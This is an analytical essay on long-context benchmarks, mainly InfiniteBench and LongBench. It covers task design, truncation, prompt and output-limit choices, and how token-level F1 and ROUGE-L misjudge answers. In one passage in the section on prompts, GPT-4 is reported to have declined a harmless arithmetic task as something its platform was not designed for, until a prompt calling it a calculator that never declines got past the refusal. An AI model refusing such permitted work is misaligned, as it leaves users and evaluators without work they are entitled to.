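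The four remaining tasks are about novels. For En.Sum the model summarises a whole book, and the gold answer is a summary from the web, with material such as readers' comments removed. En.QA has two kinds of question. Aggregation questions require the model to combine facts from different places, such as adding up everything a character spent on lunch. Filtering questions require it to find one fact among similar ones, such as the colour of a dress at two characters' second meeting. The answer is in a single passage, but the model has to use the first meeting to identify it. Zh.QA has the same kinds of question about Chinese novels. En.MC is similar to En.QA but offers four possible answers, which the annotators tried to make hard to tell apart.

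Zhang and colleagues wrote the questions themselves, and at least two others checked each annotation. They say the work was tiring and warn that some errors probably remain.

Finding a few passages is enough for InfiniteBench's three retrieval tasks and often for Code.Debug, although the InfiniteBench paper presents the suite as requiring more. These four tasks have 2,074 items, or 53% of the total. En.Sum, Math.Find, Math.Calc and the aggregation questions do require more than finding a few passages.

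### New names for the characters

Many of the English novels are famous, and Zhang and colleagues list the study-guide sites SparkNotes and CliffsNotes as sources, so the plots probably appear many times in language models' training data. To stop a model from answering from memory, the annotators replaced important names in each book, especially those of the main characters, with unrelated ones. They made the same changes in the questions, answers and summaries.

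Suppose the novel is *Jane Eyre*, with Jane renamed Martha and Mr Rochester renamed Mr Hartwell. The gold answer to "Whom does Martha marry?" is then "Mr Hartwell". A model that recognises the story and answers "Mr Rochester" is wrong. It has to read at least enough of the text to find Rochester's new name.

But that may take only a page or two. Changing the names leaves the plot intact, so a model that matches the new names to the old ones can use everything it remembers about the book. This would help it summarise the novel and rule out wrong options in En.MC. Renaming protects best against recall when the answer is itself a replaced name. Yen and colleagues describe the answers in En.QA as mostly names of people, places and the like, which is reassuring, but a model could still answer correctly from memory if the answer were a sum of money or a colour.

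The annotators also left some novels unchanged because the books were new or little known and language models failed to identify them. That was a sensible test for the models of the time, but models trained since then may well know the same books. Zhang and colleagues do not give the number of unchanged novels. The README describes the Chinese texts as "newly collected books", but their newness also offers less protection every year. The paper describes no replacement of names in the En.Dia film scripts apart from the mask, so a model that knows the film can answer from memory.

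Bai and colleagues ran the obvious check on some of the LongBench datasets by asking the questions without the source texts. Zhang and colleagues report no such test for the novels, so their results don't show how much the models remembered.

### The metric for En.QA and Zh.QA

The paper specifies ROUGE-L-Sum, a form of ROUGE-L for summaries of several sentences, as the metric for En.Sum. It doesn't specify a metric for En.QA or Zh.QA, and its general remark about exact match can't apply to them, because the README lists "ROUGE F1" for both. *TailorKV* (Yao, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a paper on reducing the memory that long inputs require, calls the metric "QA F1 Score", and LOOM-Scope's *InfiniteBench* documentation calls it "f1".

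These names can refer to different calculations, because ROUGE is a family of scores. ROUGE-1 compares single words, so its F1 is the same as token-level F1 apart from details of normalisation. ROUGE-L also depends on word order. If the gold answer is "Henry and Alice" and the model writes "Alice and Henry", token-level F1 is 1, but the longest sequence the two answers share in the same order is one word long, so ROUGE-L F1 is 0.33.

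Token-level F1 is the most likely reading, since it fits the labels of both later teams and is compatible with "ROUGE F1" in the single-word sense. The choice hardly matters when the answer is one name. Chinese is written without spaces, so scores for Chinese answers also depend on whether the program counts characters or words.

### What GPT-4's average is made of

Zhang and colleagues tested four models that were current around the end of 2023. GPT-4 and YaRN-Mistral had context windows of 128,000 tokens, while Claude 2 and Kimi-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had windows of 200,000. The GPT-4 run cost about $5,000. The researchers had no API access to Claude 2 or Kimi-Chat, so they pasted every item into a website by hand. This took three people several weeks for Claude 2.

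| Task | GPT-4 | Claude 2 | Kimi-Chat | YaRN-Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve.PassKey | 100.00 | 97.80 | 98.14 | 92.71 |
| Retrieve.Number | 100.00 | 98.14 | 95.42 | 56.61 |
| Retrieve.KV | 89.00 | 65.40 | 53.60 | 0.00 |
| En.Sum | 14.73 | 14.45 | 17.93 | 9.09 |
| En.QA | 22.22 | 11.97 | 16.52 | 9.55 |
| En.MC | 67.25 | 62.88 | 72.49 | 27.95 |
| En.Dia | 8.50 | 46.50 | 11.50 | 7.50 |
| Zh.QA | 23.06 | 10.53 | 18.62 | 16.98 |
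| Code.Debug | 39.59 | 2.28 | 18.02 | 0.76 |
| Code.Run | 23.25 | 2.50 | 2.00 | 1.25 |
| Math.Calc | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Math.Find | 60.00 | 32.29 | 12.57 | 17.14 |
| Average of all 12 | 45.63 | 37.06 | 34.73 | 19.96 |
| Average of the three retrieval tasks | 96.33 | 87.11 | 82.39 | 49.77 |
| Average of the other nine | 28.73 | 20.38 | 18.85 | 10.02 |

GPT-4 averages 45.63 over the 12 tasks, for a total of 547.6 points. The three retrieval tasks supply 289 of those points, or 53%, and its average over the other nine tasks is 28.73. Retrieval's share is higher for the other models, at 59% for Claude 2 and Kimi-Chat and 62% for YaRN-Mistral.

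Leaving out the retrieval tasks lowers every model's average a great deal but doesn't change their order. GPT-4's lead over Claude 2 shrinks only from 8.6 points to 8.4. The retrieval tasks therefore make all four models look better at long texts than they were on the rest of the suite, but GPT-4's lead comes more from Code.Debug, Math.Find and Code.Run than from retrieval.

Claude 2 ranks second on average only because of En.Dia, where it scored 46.50 and no other model scored above 11.50. Zhang and colleagues don't explain this gap. Without En.Dia, Kimi-Chat averages 36.8 and Claude 2 averages 36.2. A result on 200 film-script items is weak evidence that Claude 2 handles long texts better than Kimi-Chat, especially since Kimi-Chat scored higher on all four tasks about novels.

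Even the average of the other nine tasks combines scores that mean different things. Random guessing should score about 25 on En.MC and Code.Debug, but a model can score far below that if it often fails to choose an option, because those answers get zero. The En.Sum metric measures shared wording, so a score of 15 doesn't mean that 15% of the summaries were good. Every model scored near zero on the 50 Math.Calc items, so including that task mainly lowered the averages.

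Yen and colleagues ran six leading models of 2024 on InfiniteBench with inputs of 128,000 tokens, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model scored lower than the 8-billion-parameter one. They regard this as a sign that the benchmark is unreliable. Their suspicion is reasonable, but the ranking alone doesn't prove that the tasks are at fault, because a larger model can be worse at very long inputs.

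### Answers in the middle of the text

In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues reported that some models do worse when the relevant information is near the middle of a long input, a pattern known as "lost in the middle". Zhang and colleagues looked for it in three tasks where the answer has a known position, and found no consistent trend. GPT-4 did better with answers near the beginning on Retrieve.KV, but with later ones on En.Dia. Position made little difference to Claude 2. Kimi-Chat and YaRN-Mistral did best when the answer was near the end. Kimi-Chat's score on Retrieve.KV fell steeply when the answer was in the middle, but only because middle truncation had removed it from the input.

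Zhang and colleagues suggest that the pattern occurs only with certain models and tasks. The earlier experiments used other models and inputs of at most 16,000 tokens, about an eighth of the length here. They also mainly involved questions about documents. Both studies used the key-value task, where even the earlier results showed no very clear drop.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence against a general effect is thin. An effect of position can't appear in the scores of a model that always finds the pass key, as GPT-4 did, or always fails, as YaRN-Mistral did on Retrieve.KV. The results do show that not every model scores low when the answer is in the middle, but they don't rule out a large effect on questions about real documents.

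### Which tasks recent papers use

Many recent papers on the KV cache, the stored keys and values of a long input, leave out some of the tasks. *LOCKS* (2026) uses 11, dropping Math.Calc because its outputs are very long. *ReST-KV* (2026) uses ten and *SeKV* (2026) nine. Yao and colleagues use a different set of nine. *Moment-KV* (2026), which is about generating long outputs, uses only En.Sum. Inspect Evals, a UK government collection of AI tests, has a version of InfiniteBench that omits the three tasks requiring ROUGE.

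The table shows the effect of these choices on the same set of answers, using GPT-4's original scores.

| Selection | Tasks left out | GPT-4's average |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 tasks | none | 45.6 |
| Yao and colleagues, 9 tasks | Math.Calc, Code.Run, Retrieve.KV | 48.4 |
| *LOCKS*, 11 tasks | Math.Calc | 49.8 |
| *ReST-KV*, 10 tasks | Math.Calc, Code.Run | 52.4 |
| Inspect Evals, 9 tasks | En.Sum, En.QA, Zh.QA | 54.2 |
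| *SeKV*, 9 tasks | Math.Calc, Code.Run, Zh.QA | 55.7 |

The average for the same model answers varies by ten points depending on which tasks are included. Most subsets raise the average because they tend to drop tasks on which models score close to zero and keep the easy retrieval tasks.

In 2025, Yao and colleagues reported that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, averaged 44.0 on nine of the tasks before any compression. The GPT-4 of 2023 averaged 48.4 on the same nine. Llama's average includes 100.0 on Retrieve.PassKey and 99.3 on Retrieve.Number. On the other seven tasks it averaged 28.1, compared with GPT-4's 33.6. Llama did better on En.Sum (26.8 against 14.7) and En.Dia (19.0 against 8.5), and about as well on En.MC (65.9 against 67.3). It did much worse on Math.Find (34.0 against 60.0) and Code.Debug (22.8 against 39.6).

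Llama's 44.0 is also far above the 24.66 that Xu and colleagues reported for the same model over all 12 tasks. The choice of tasks explains part of this difference. But even if Llama had scored zero on the three tasks that Yao and colleagues left out, its average over all 12 would have been 33.0, more than eight points above 24.66. The two teams must therefore also have differed in how they ran or scored the tasks.

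Scores from other repeated runs differ just as much. ChatGLM3-6B-128K scored 10.48 on En.MC in the README and 39.74 in LOOM-Scope's measurements. Yi-6B-200K scored 9.20 on En.QA in the official results and 18.2 in those of Yao and colleagues.

Small samples are a further problem. *LOCKS* reports that GLM-4-9B-Chat-1M, an open model with a million-token window, averages 43.0 with its full memory and 43.6 with compressed memory. The 95% intervals for several of its tasks extend more than ten points in either direction, which implies only about 50 items per task. At that size, a 0.6-point difference over 11 tasks amounts to roughly three answers, far too few to show that compression improved the model.

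The results of Yao and colleagues also raise doubts about what Math.Find can measure in this kind of research. They tested StreamingLLM, a method that keeps only the beginning and end of the text, here 1,024 tokens in all. With it, Llama's score on Retrieve.PassKey fell from 100.0 to 3.3, but its score on Math.Find stayed at 34.0, although nobody could reliably find the median of such a long list from two short pieces of it. The likely reason is that the model uses the entire input to produce the first token of its answer, and the compression affects only the tokens after that. A Math.Find answer averages 1.3 tokens, so the model has usually finished answering before it loses any text. A pass key takes two tokens, so the compression can affect the second.

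## How truncation, prompts and output limits change a score

Different teams have reported very different InfiniteBench scores for the same model, partly because they differ in how they truncate texts that are too long, word the prompt and limit the answer's length. Any of these choices can move a score by tens of points.

### What middle truncation removes

For an input *S* of *L* tokens and a model with a window of *M* tokens, Bai and colleagues write the rule for middle truncation as

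*S*[1 : *L*] → *S*[1 : ⌊*M*/2⌋] + *S*[*L* − ⌊*M*/2⌋ − 1 : *L*],

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. If the input has 10,000 tokens and the window holds 4,000, the model receives tokens 1 to 2,000 and 7,999 to 10,000. (That is two tokens too many, presumably a slip in the notation. In practice the evaluator has to cut a little more anyway, to leave room for the answer.) Keeping both ends protects the question, without which a model couldn't answer at all.

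How much truncation lowers a score depends on the task. Llama2-7B-chat-4k could take in roughly 3,000 English words, about a sixth of an average NarrativeQA text. It still scored 18.7, compared with 7.9 when given no text and 23.6 for GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k, which could take in about two-thirds of the text. In TREC, truncation only removes some of several hundred worked examples, and Llama2 scored 61.5 to GPT-3.5's 68.0. In English passage retrieval, however, it removes about two-thirds of the 30 passages, often including the right one. Llama2 scored 9.8 and GPT-3.5 scored 71.0, but even a model that made no mistakes with the text in Llama2's window would have found the right passage only about a third of the time.

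To test whether models benefit from longer inputs, Bai and colleagues ran GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k, ChatGLM2-6B-32k and Vicuna-v1.5-7B-16k on LongBench with inputs cut to 4,000 tokens, to 8,000 tokens and to each model's maximum. GPT-3.5 and ChatGLM2 scored higher when they received more text. Bai and colleagues concluded that truncated text is not enough for LongBench's tasks. This is true of the average, but the experiment doesn't show that every task needs the full text, because passage retrieval alone would produce part of the rise. If cutting inputs to 4,000 tokens reduced GPT-3.5's score on English passage retrieval from 71.0 to a third of that, its overall score would fall by 2.6 points even if its other scores stayed the same.

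Truncation removes much more of the text on InfiniteBench. The Chinese novels in Zh.QA average 2,068,600 tokens, so a 128,000-token window holds about 6% of the average novel. The table compares this with En.QA, whose inputs average 192,600 tokens.

| Model | Window | Share of average En.QA input | En.QA score | Share of average Zh.QA input | Zh.QA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 128,000 | 66% | 22.22 | 6% | 23.06 |
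| YaRN-Mistral | 128,000 | 66% | 9.55 | 6% | 16.98 |
| Kimi-Chat | 200,000 | all | 16.52 | 10% | 18.62 |
| Claude 2 | 200,000 | all | 11.97 | 10% | 10.53 |

Three of the four models scored higher on the novels they saw far less of. If each answer depended on one passage, and these passages were spread evenly through novels of average length, GPT-4 could have found about 6% of them, but its score was almost four times that.

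GPT-4's score of 23.06 doesn't show that it understood two-million-token books, because it never received a whole one. There are several possible explanations for the score. The evidence may often be near the beginning or end of the book, or GPT-4 may have known some of the novels or guessed well. The metric also gives partial credit, and the Chinese questions may be easier. The average length may mislead too, because a few very long novels can raise it. For example, two novels of 500,000 and 3.6 million tokens average about two million, but a window of 128,000 tokens holds 26% of one and 4% of the other, or 15% on average. Asking the same questions without the novels would help separate these explanations.

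Truncation can also affect inputs that should fit in a model's context window. Retrieve.KV inputs average 121,100 tokens and Kimi-Chat's advertised window was 200,000 tokens, yet truncation removed some of the answers. Kimi-Chat's tokenizer may have split the random codes into more tokens than Zhang and colleagues counted, or its website may have accepted less text than the company advertised.

In HELMET, Yen and colleagues cut the same English novels from the end instead of the middle. They measure length in Llama 2 tokens for every model, so that all models receive the same text. With a limit of 128,000 tokens, cutting a 192,600-token novel from the end leaves the first two-thirds, while cutting the middle leaves the first and last thirds. However well a model reads, it can therefore miss a question about the ending in one benchmark and a question about the middle in the other because the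 relevant text was cut.

An evaluator can also choose which parts of a text to keep. *Dynamic Chunking and Selection for Reading Comprehension of Ultra-Long Context* (Sheng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) splits a text where neighbouring sentences differ most in meaning, so that a cut is less likely to separate words that belong together. A small trained classifier then estimates whether each chunk could help answer the question, and the model receives the best chunks in their original order. On three models with 4,000- or 8,000-token windows, this approach beat recent competing methods on most of 12 question-answering datasets. The scores depend on both the classifier and the model, so they aren't comparable with scores from middle truncation.

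### Why some scores are below chance

In Code.Debug, the model must pick which of four functions contains an error, so random guessing would get about 98 of the 394 items right, or 25%. Claude 2 scored 2.28% (nine items) and YaRN-Mistral scored 0.76% (three items). Outputs that name none of the options score zero, which can explain results too low to be bad luck. If Claude 2 had guessed at random whenever it gave a valid option, its score would mean that it gave one on only about 9% of the items.

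For YaRN-Mistral, the settings are a likely cause. Its prompt included instructions to find the four functions, repeat their content, inspect the code and only then answer, but it ended with "The correct option is:", which invites an immediate answer. The output limit was five tokens, so a model that followed the instructions would have reached it within the first line of code. On En.MC, the prompt ended with the same words, but the model only had to give a letter and the limit was 40 tokens. YaRN-Mistral scored 27.95 there, which is also about what guessing would give but shows that the model could produce valid options.

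Claude 2's result is harder to explain. Zhang and colleagues list no output limit for it. The model may have named a function instead of giving a letter, or the scoring program may have failed to find the letter in a longer reply. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 22.8 in tests by Yao and colleagues. That is ten times Claude 2's score but still about what guessing would give, so the difference is not evidence that Llama is better at finding bugs.

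GPT-4's score depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. It scored 15.74 (62 correct answers) when Zhang and colleagues asked it to think step by step, and 39.59 (156 correct answers) when they told it to locate the functions in the options and repeat their content before inspecting them. They call the second technique context recalling and suggest that a model reasons better about a passage it has just copied out. That may well be right, since copying brings four scattered functions together at the end of the input. But 15.74 is below the 25 expected from guessing, so GPT-4 must often have failed to give a valid option with the first prompt. Guessing a valid option every time would raise the score to about 25 without any ability to find bugs, so answer format may account for more than a third of the gain.

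GPT-4's published average of 45.63 includes the higher result. With the lower one, the average would be 43.6, so changing one prompt in one task shifts the average for the whole suite by about two points.

For Math.Calc, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4 a special prompt that described it as a calculator that never declines. With other wordings, GPT-4 tended to decline the task, saying that the platform wasn't designed for it. They gave the other three models a plainer version of the prompt.

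### Output limits and models that reason first

Bai and colleagues set a limit for each LongBench dataset to stop models from writing endlessly.

| Output limit | Datasets |
|---|---|
| 32 tokens | HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA, MuSiQue, TriviaQA, all three synthetic tasks |
| 64 tokens | both versions of MultiFieldQA, TREC, LSHT, both code datasets |
| 128 tokens | NarrativeQA, Qasper, DuReader, SAMSum |
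| 512 tokens | all four summarisation datasets |

A 32-token output limit allows about 24 English words. That is plenty for a name or a date, and the prompts for the three multi-hop datasets include an instruction to give only the answer. But it is far too little for a model that works through the steps first. For example, one question is about the debt-to-GDP ratio of the country where Anthony Ukpo served in government. A model might begin by writing that Ukpo was a minister in Nigeria, so the question must concern Nigeria's ratio. That uses most of the 32 tokens before the model has looked for the number. The scoring program then compares an unfinished explanation with the reference answer, "11 percent".

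These limits date from 2023, but recent papers such as *RefineKV* still use them. They do little harm when both versions of a model answer directly, but they are a serious problem when one model answers immediately and another reasons first. The second can score close to zero on questions it would have answered correctly if allowed a few more sentences.

Raising the output limit solves only part of the problem. For the few-shot tasks, LongBench's program scores only the first line of the output, so a model that starts with an explanation loses the item however high the limit is. Reasoning also takes up space in the context window. If a model with a 128,000-token window needs 16,000 tokens for its reasoning, the evaluator can give it at most 112,000 tokens of input and must truncate more texts.

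Switching the model's reasoning off keeps the original limits usable, but the score then applies only to a mode that many users may never choose. A better approach is to give the reasoning its own token limit and score only the final answer. This is fair to the model, but the score isn't comparable with older results obtained under the 32-token limit.

The correct output for an InfiniteBench Math.Calc item averages 43,900 tokens, but Zhang and colleagues stopped YaRN-Mistral's output at 30,000. With that limit, even a perfect model could have earned at most about 68% of the credit on an item of average length. The limit made no difference to YaRN-Mistral's score, which was zero.

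### Worked examples in the prompt

Neither suite gives the model an example of a good answer to a question about a document. Yen and colleagues tested whether this matters by adding two worked examples to the prompt, with inputs of 128,000 tokens. They averaged each result over three random samples. The table shows results for six of their 11 models on InfiniteBench's questions about English novels. A base model hasn't yet been trained to follow instructions.

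| Model | En.QA, no examples | En.QA, two examples | En.MC, no examples | En.MC, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 49.1 | 51.3 | 73.7 | 76.3 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 29.8 | 48.6 | 75.3 | 72.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28.8 | 47.1 | 72.0 | 69.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 46.4 | 47.2 | 83.6 | 83.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 29.1 | 37.9 | 49.7 | 52.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 36.1 | 36.6 | 55.3 | 53.3 |

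Without examples in the prompt, the August version of GPT-4o appears to be 19 points worse at En.QA than the May version, and no better than a small Llama model. With two examples, it is less than three points behind the May version and almost 11 points ahead of the Llama model. Of the 11 models, ten scored higher on En.QA with the examples and one scored the same.

The examples probably improve the form of the answers more than the reading. Yen and colleagues replaced the book in each example with a short placeholder, so the examples can't teach a model to find anything in a long text. They also made no consistent difference to En.MC, where five scores rose and six fell. In En.QA, a model can lose credit for a correct answer that is too long, which isn't a risk when the answer is a letter. (An instruction about the desired length can have a similar effect.)

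Examples in the prompt can also lower a score. On HELMET's key-value task, they reduced the May version of GPT-4o's score from 99.3 to 36.7. An evaluator therefore has to check their effect on each task.

Yen and colleagues also credit better prompting with raising the scores of Meta's small Llama 3.2 models. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 2.2 on En.MC and 1.6 on En.QA with InfiniteBench's original code, but 42.0 and 20.6 in HELMET. The worked examples can't be the main reason, because without them the model still scored 36.0 and 17.8. In the original setup, it also found only 1.7% of the pass keys, while most models find nearly all of them. Something more basic seems to have gone wrong in that run, such as inputs slightly longer than the model could handle.

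In the same set of runs, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored below the 8B version on InfiniteBench. Over the nine tasks that Yen and colleagues list, the 70B model averaged 43.7 and the 8B model 46.7. (They also report averages of 39.7 and 44.1, which seem to include a tenth task.) The reversal comes from Retrieve.KV alone, where the larger model scored 2.6 and the smaller one 55.0. Without that task, the 70B model leads by 48.9 to 45.6.

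The 70B model can do this kind of retrieval under other conditions. In HELMET, it averaged 90.7 at 128,000 tokens on four synthetic tasks, including a key-value task. If the four tasks count equally, it must have scored at least about 63 on the key-value task, even with perfect scores on the others. So the 2.6 probably reflects the particular prompt and inputs more than the model's ability.

### Choosing the tasks and reporting the settings

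Few developers run a whole suite. Yen and colleagues reviewed 12 papers and reports on long-context models and found that 11 used synthetic tasks, three used InfiniteBench's question answering, and none used all of InfiniteBench.

The choice of tasks changed GPT-4's InfiniteBench average by ten points, and on LongBench it can change which model scores higher. Yao and colleagues use 13 of the 21 LongBench datasets, all English or code. Sheng and colleagues test only question answering, and six of their datasets also appear in LongBench. The table shows the 2023 scores of LongChat and Vicuna under these selections.

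| Selection from LongBench | LongChat | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| All 21 datasets, macro-average | 31.6 | 30.5 |
| The 13 datasets of Yao and colleagues, plain mean | 38.3 | 36.1 |
| All eight question-answering datasets, plain mean | 24.6 | 25.3 |
| The six that Sheng and colleagues also use, plain mean | 24.6 | 23.3 |

Vicuna scores higher on average across all eight question-answering datasets, but LongChat scores higher on average across the six English ones. The ranking changes because Vicuna does much better on the Chinese MultiFieldQA.

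Using the official code doesn't remove every uncertainty. When Yen and colleagues ran GPT-4 with InfiniteBench's code, it scored 58.8 on Retrieve.KV, compared with 89.0 in the original paper, and 75.9 on En.MC, compared with 67.3. They may have used a different version of GPT-4, so the name alone is not enough to identify a model. For others to interpret or repeat a result on either suite, a paper needs to state:

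- the exact version of the model, and whether it reasoned before answering;
- the maximum input length, the tokeniser used to measure it, which part of a long text the evaluator cut, and how many items lost text;
- the full prompt for each task, including any worked examples and chat formatting;
- the output limit, whether reasoning counts towards it, how many outputs reached it, and how the model chose each token;
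- how the program extracts an answer, and how many outputs contained no valid one;
- the tasks, the number of items in each, and the kind of average.

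## How token-level F1 is calculated and why short gold answers distort it

For eight of LongBench's datasets, and most likely for InfiniteBench's En.QA and Zh.QA, a short program compares the model's answer with the gold answer by calculating token-level F1. The score depends only on the words in the two answers, not on the length of the document. When the gold answer is two or three words long, a few extra words in the output change the score substantially.

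### The calculation, step by step

Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, used this score for a dataset of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia articles, and many later datasets adopted it. The program does the following:

1. It converts the output and the gold answer to lower case, deletes punctuation, deletes the words "a", "an" and "the", and removes extra spaces.
2. It splits both texts into words at the spaces.
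3. It counts the words they share. A repeated word counts only as often as it occurs in both texts, so "Paris Paris Paris" shares one word with "Paris".
4. It divides the number of shared words by the length of the output to get precision, and by the length of the gold answer to get recall.
5. It takes the harmonic mean of precision and recall, or 0 if the texts share no word.
6. If the question has several gold answers, it repeats the comparison with each and keeps the best score.

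The dataset's score is the mean over all questions, multiplied by 100. If the output has *p* words, the gold answer has *g* and they share *c*, then precision is *c*/*p*, recall is *c*/*g*, and the harmonic mean simplifies to

F1 = 2*c* / (*p* + *g*).

In the flood-defence example, the gold answer was "Regional Water Board" and the model wrote "It was the Regional Water Board." After step 1, the output has five words, three of which are in the gold answer, so F1 is 6/8 = 0.75. The wrong answer "Regional Electricity Board" shares two of its three words with the gold answer, so its F1 is 4/6 = 0.67.

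LongBench's scoring closely follows SQuAD's. On Hugging Face, a copy of LongBench's scoring code has the same cleaning function as the official SQuAD script and counts shared words in the same way. LongBench's README on GitHub describes the stored answers to each question as a list of all true answers, and the evaluation script keeps the best score among them.

Because only the best score is kept, extra gold answers can raise a result but never lower it. This matters when comparing models with people. *MeeQA* (2023), a dataset of questions about meetings, has several human answers to each question. A model can be compared with all *n* of them, but a person's answer only with the other *n* − 1. *MeeQA* removes this advantage by scoring the model against each possible set of *n* − 1 answers and averaging the results.

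Chinese has no spaces to split at, so LongBench first divides both texts into words with a program called jieba. LongBench then cleans each word, removing both Chinese and Western punctuation, and discards any words left empty. Chinese has no articles to delete, and the rest of the calculation is the same.

The score therefore depends on where jieba places word boundaries. In its standard mode, jieba treats 清华大学 (Tsinghua University) as one word. If a model answers with the usual short form, 清华, its answer shares no word with the gold answer and scores 0. In English, "Tsinghua" scores 0.67 against "Tsinghua University".

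DuReader, LongBench's other Chinese question-answering dataset, uses ROUGE-L instead of F1, but a software project's guide, *Accuracy testing of Sparse method*, names F1 as the metric for both Chinese datasets. Anyone comparing the guide's DuReader scores with published ones should check which scoring function produced them.

### The penalty for extra words

Suppose an output contains all *g* words of the gold answer and *k* other words. Recall is 1 and precision is *g*/(*g* + *k*), so

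F1 = 2*g* / (2*g* + *k*).

A correct answer loses half its credit when the output is three times as long as the gold answer (*k* = 2*g*). The table shows the score for four gold answer lengths.

| Words in the gold answer | No extra words | 4 extra | 9 extra | 30 extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.40 |

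Some penalty for extra words is necessary, because without one a model could get full marks by copying out the entire document. With a three-word gold answer and a 10,000-word document, that strategy gets an F1 of 0.0006. But the same formula lowers the score of a correct three-word answer by 60% when the model adds nine words of ordinary explanation.

Gold answers in the datasets behind LongBench are short. *NLQuAD* (Soleimani, Monz and Worring, 2021) gives average lengths of two words for HotpotQA and TriviaQA and five for NarrativeQA. In InfiniteBench, En.QA answers average 4.8 model tokens, which is about three or four English words and may be fewer when the answer is an unusual name. Most of these questions therefore belong in the upper half of the table, where scores fall fastest.

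Both suites use prompts that request short answers to try to prevent this problem. LongBench's NarrativeQA prompt, for example, requests a single phrase if possible, and Zhang and colleagues added "Be very concise" to InfiniteBench's En.QA prompt. A model that follows these instructions loses little F1, but the score then also measures instruction-following. Bai and colleagues list this dependence among LongBench's limitations.

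The effect can be as large as the gap between a weak model and a strong one. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 39% lower on En.QA when Yen and colleagues left the two worked examples out of the prompt. Adding four words to every correct three-word answer would lower the F1 for those answers by 40%. This doesn't prove that wordiness caused the whole drop, but it shows that an ordinary amount would be enough.

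### Right answers that score below wrong ones

If the gold answer is "Paris" and a model writes "The answer to the question is Paris", the program deletes both instances of "the" and compares the remaining five words with one. F1 is 2/6 = 0.33. If the gold answer is "Mary Anne Smith" and a model writes "John Smith", precision is 1/2 and recall is 1/3. F1 is 2/5 = 0.40, so this wrong answer scores higher than the correct answer in the first example.

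The table gives further cases, all scored by LongBench's rules for English.

| Gold answer | Output | Correct? | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | The answer to the question is Paris | yes | 0.33 |
| Mary Anne Smith | John Smith | no | 0.40 |
| 14 March 2019 | 14 March 2018 | no | 0.67 |
| 14 March 2019 | 14/03/2019 | yes | 0.00 |
| 11 percent | 11% | yes | 0.67 |
| 11 percent | 1.1 percent | no | 1.00 |
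| physician | doctor | yes | 0.00 |
| The plan was not approved | The plan was approved | no | 0.86 |
| The plan was not approved | It was rejected | yes | 0.29 |
| yes | Yes, it does | yes | 0.50 |
| unanswerable | The article does not say | yes | 0.00 |

Several of these results come from the cleaning step. The program deletes punctuation without inserting a space, so "14/03/2019" becomes the single word "14032019", which matches nothing. Likewise, "1.1" becomes "11", so an answer that is wrong by a factor of ten gets full marks. The program also deletes articles, so when the gold answer is the letter A, as in a blood group, the cleaned gold answer is empty and every output scores 0, including "A".

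Synonyms earn no credit because the scoring program compares spellings. *Quasar* (2017), a dataset of trivia questions, reports that human testers lost credit for entering "0" when the gold answer was "zero". Adding gold answers helps only with variants that someone thought of in advance.

Leaving out "not" reverses a statement's meaning but lowers F1 only slightly, because "not" is one word among several. The longer the statement, the smaller the drop. "It was rejected" conveys the right meaning but shares only the word "was" with the gold answer.

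For yes-or-no questions, F1 works like accuracy as long as the model replies with a single word. Adding an explanation lowers the score quickly. If the gold answer is "yes", the reply "Yes, because the authors tested it on two datasets" has eight words after cleaning and scores 2/9 = 0.22. The reply "Yes or no" doesn't answer the question, yet it scores 0.50 whichever answer is right.

Questions without an answer raise a similar problem. If the gold answer in Qasper is "unanswerable", the output "This question is unanswerable" scores 0.40, and a model that expresses the same judgement in its own words usually scores 0. *MeeQA* scores these questions separately, giving 1 if the model predicts "no answer" and 0 otherwise. This removes partial credit where it makes no sense, but if the model writes freely, someone still has to decide which phrases count as "no answer".

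Partial credit for wrong answers is a more serious problem with long documents. A novel may have four characters called Smith, and a government report may give the same statistic for ten successive years. A model that misses details is likely to confuse such items, and they tend to share words with the gold answer. InfiniteBench, for example, has a question about the colour of a dress at two characters' second meeting. If the gold answer is "green silk dress" and the model answers "blue silk dress", which is the dress from the first meeting, it scores an F1 of two-thirds despite making the mistake the question was designed to detect.

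### What an average of 40 can mean

An F1 score between 0 and 1 can belong to a right or a wrong answer, so the average over a dataset is also ambiguous. The four sets below each have 100 answers, three-word gold answers, and an average F1 of 40 out of 100. Precision and recall are averages on the same scale.

| The 100 answers | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 match the gold answer exactly, 60 share no word with it | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
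| All contain the gold answer and nine other words | 100 | 25 | 100 | 40 |
| All are wrong in the same way as "John Smith" | 0 | 50 | 33 | 40 |
| 10 match exactly, 40 add nine words, 35 are like "John Smith", 15 share no word | 50 | 38 | 62 | 40 |

A model can have an average F1 of 40 with any number of correct answers, from none to all. Real results are probably mixed, since few models are consistently wordy or consistently almost right, but the average doesn't show how many answers of each kind there were.

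Publishing precision and recall separately would help show why a model's F1 is low. Recall far above precision suggests that the model tends to add words to correct answers. The scoring program already calculates both numbers for every question, so this would require no extra computation, but LongBench's results contain only F1. Readers would still need to look at a sample of the outputs, because recall also rises when a model lists several candidate answers and one is right.

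### How ROUGE-L and edit similarity differ

ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even if other words come between them. If that sequence has *L* words and precision and recall have equal weight, the score is 2*L*/(*p* + *g*). Some software weights precision and recall differently, so ROUGE-L scores for the same pair of texts can differ.

ROUGE-L corrects one fault of F1 by taking word order into account. If the gold answer is "The union sued the company" and a model writes "The company sued the union", all the words match and F1 is 1. The longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both answers is "the sued the", so ROUGE-L is 0.60, which is still high for an answer that reverses the parties.

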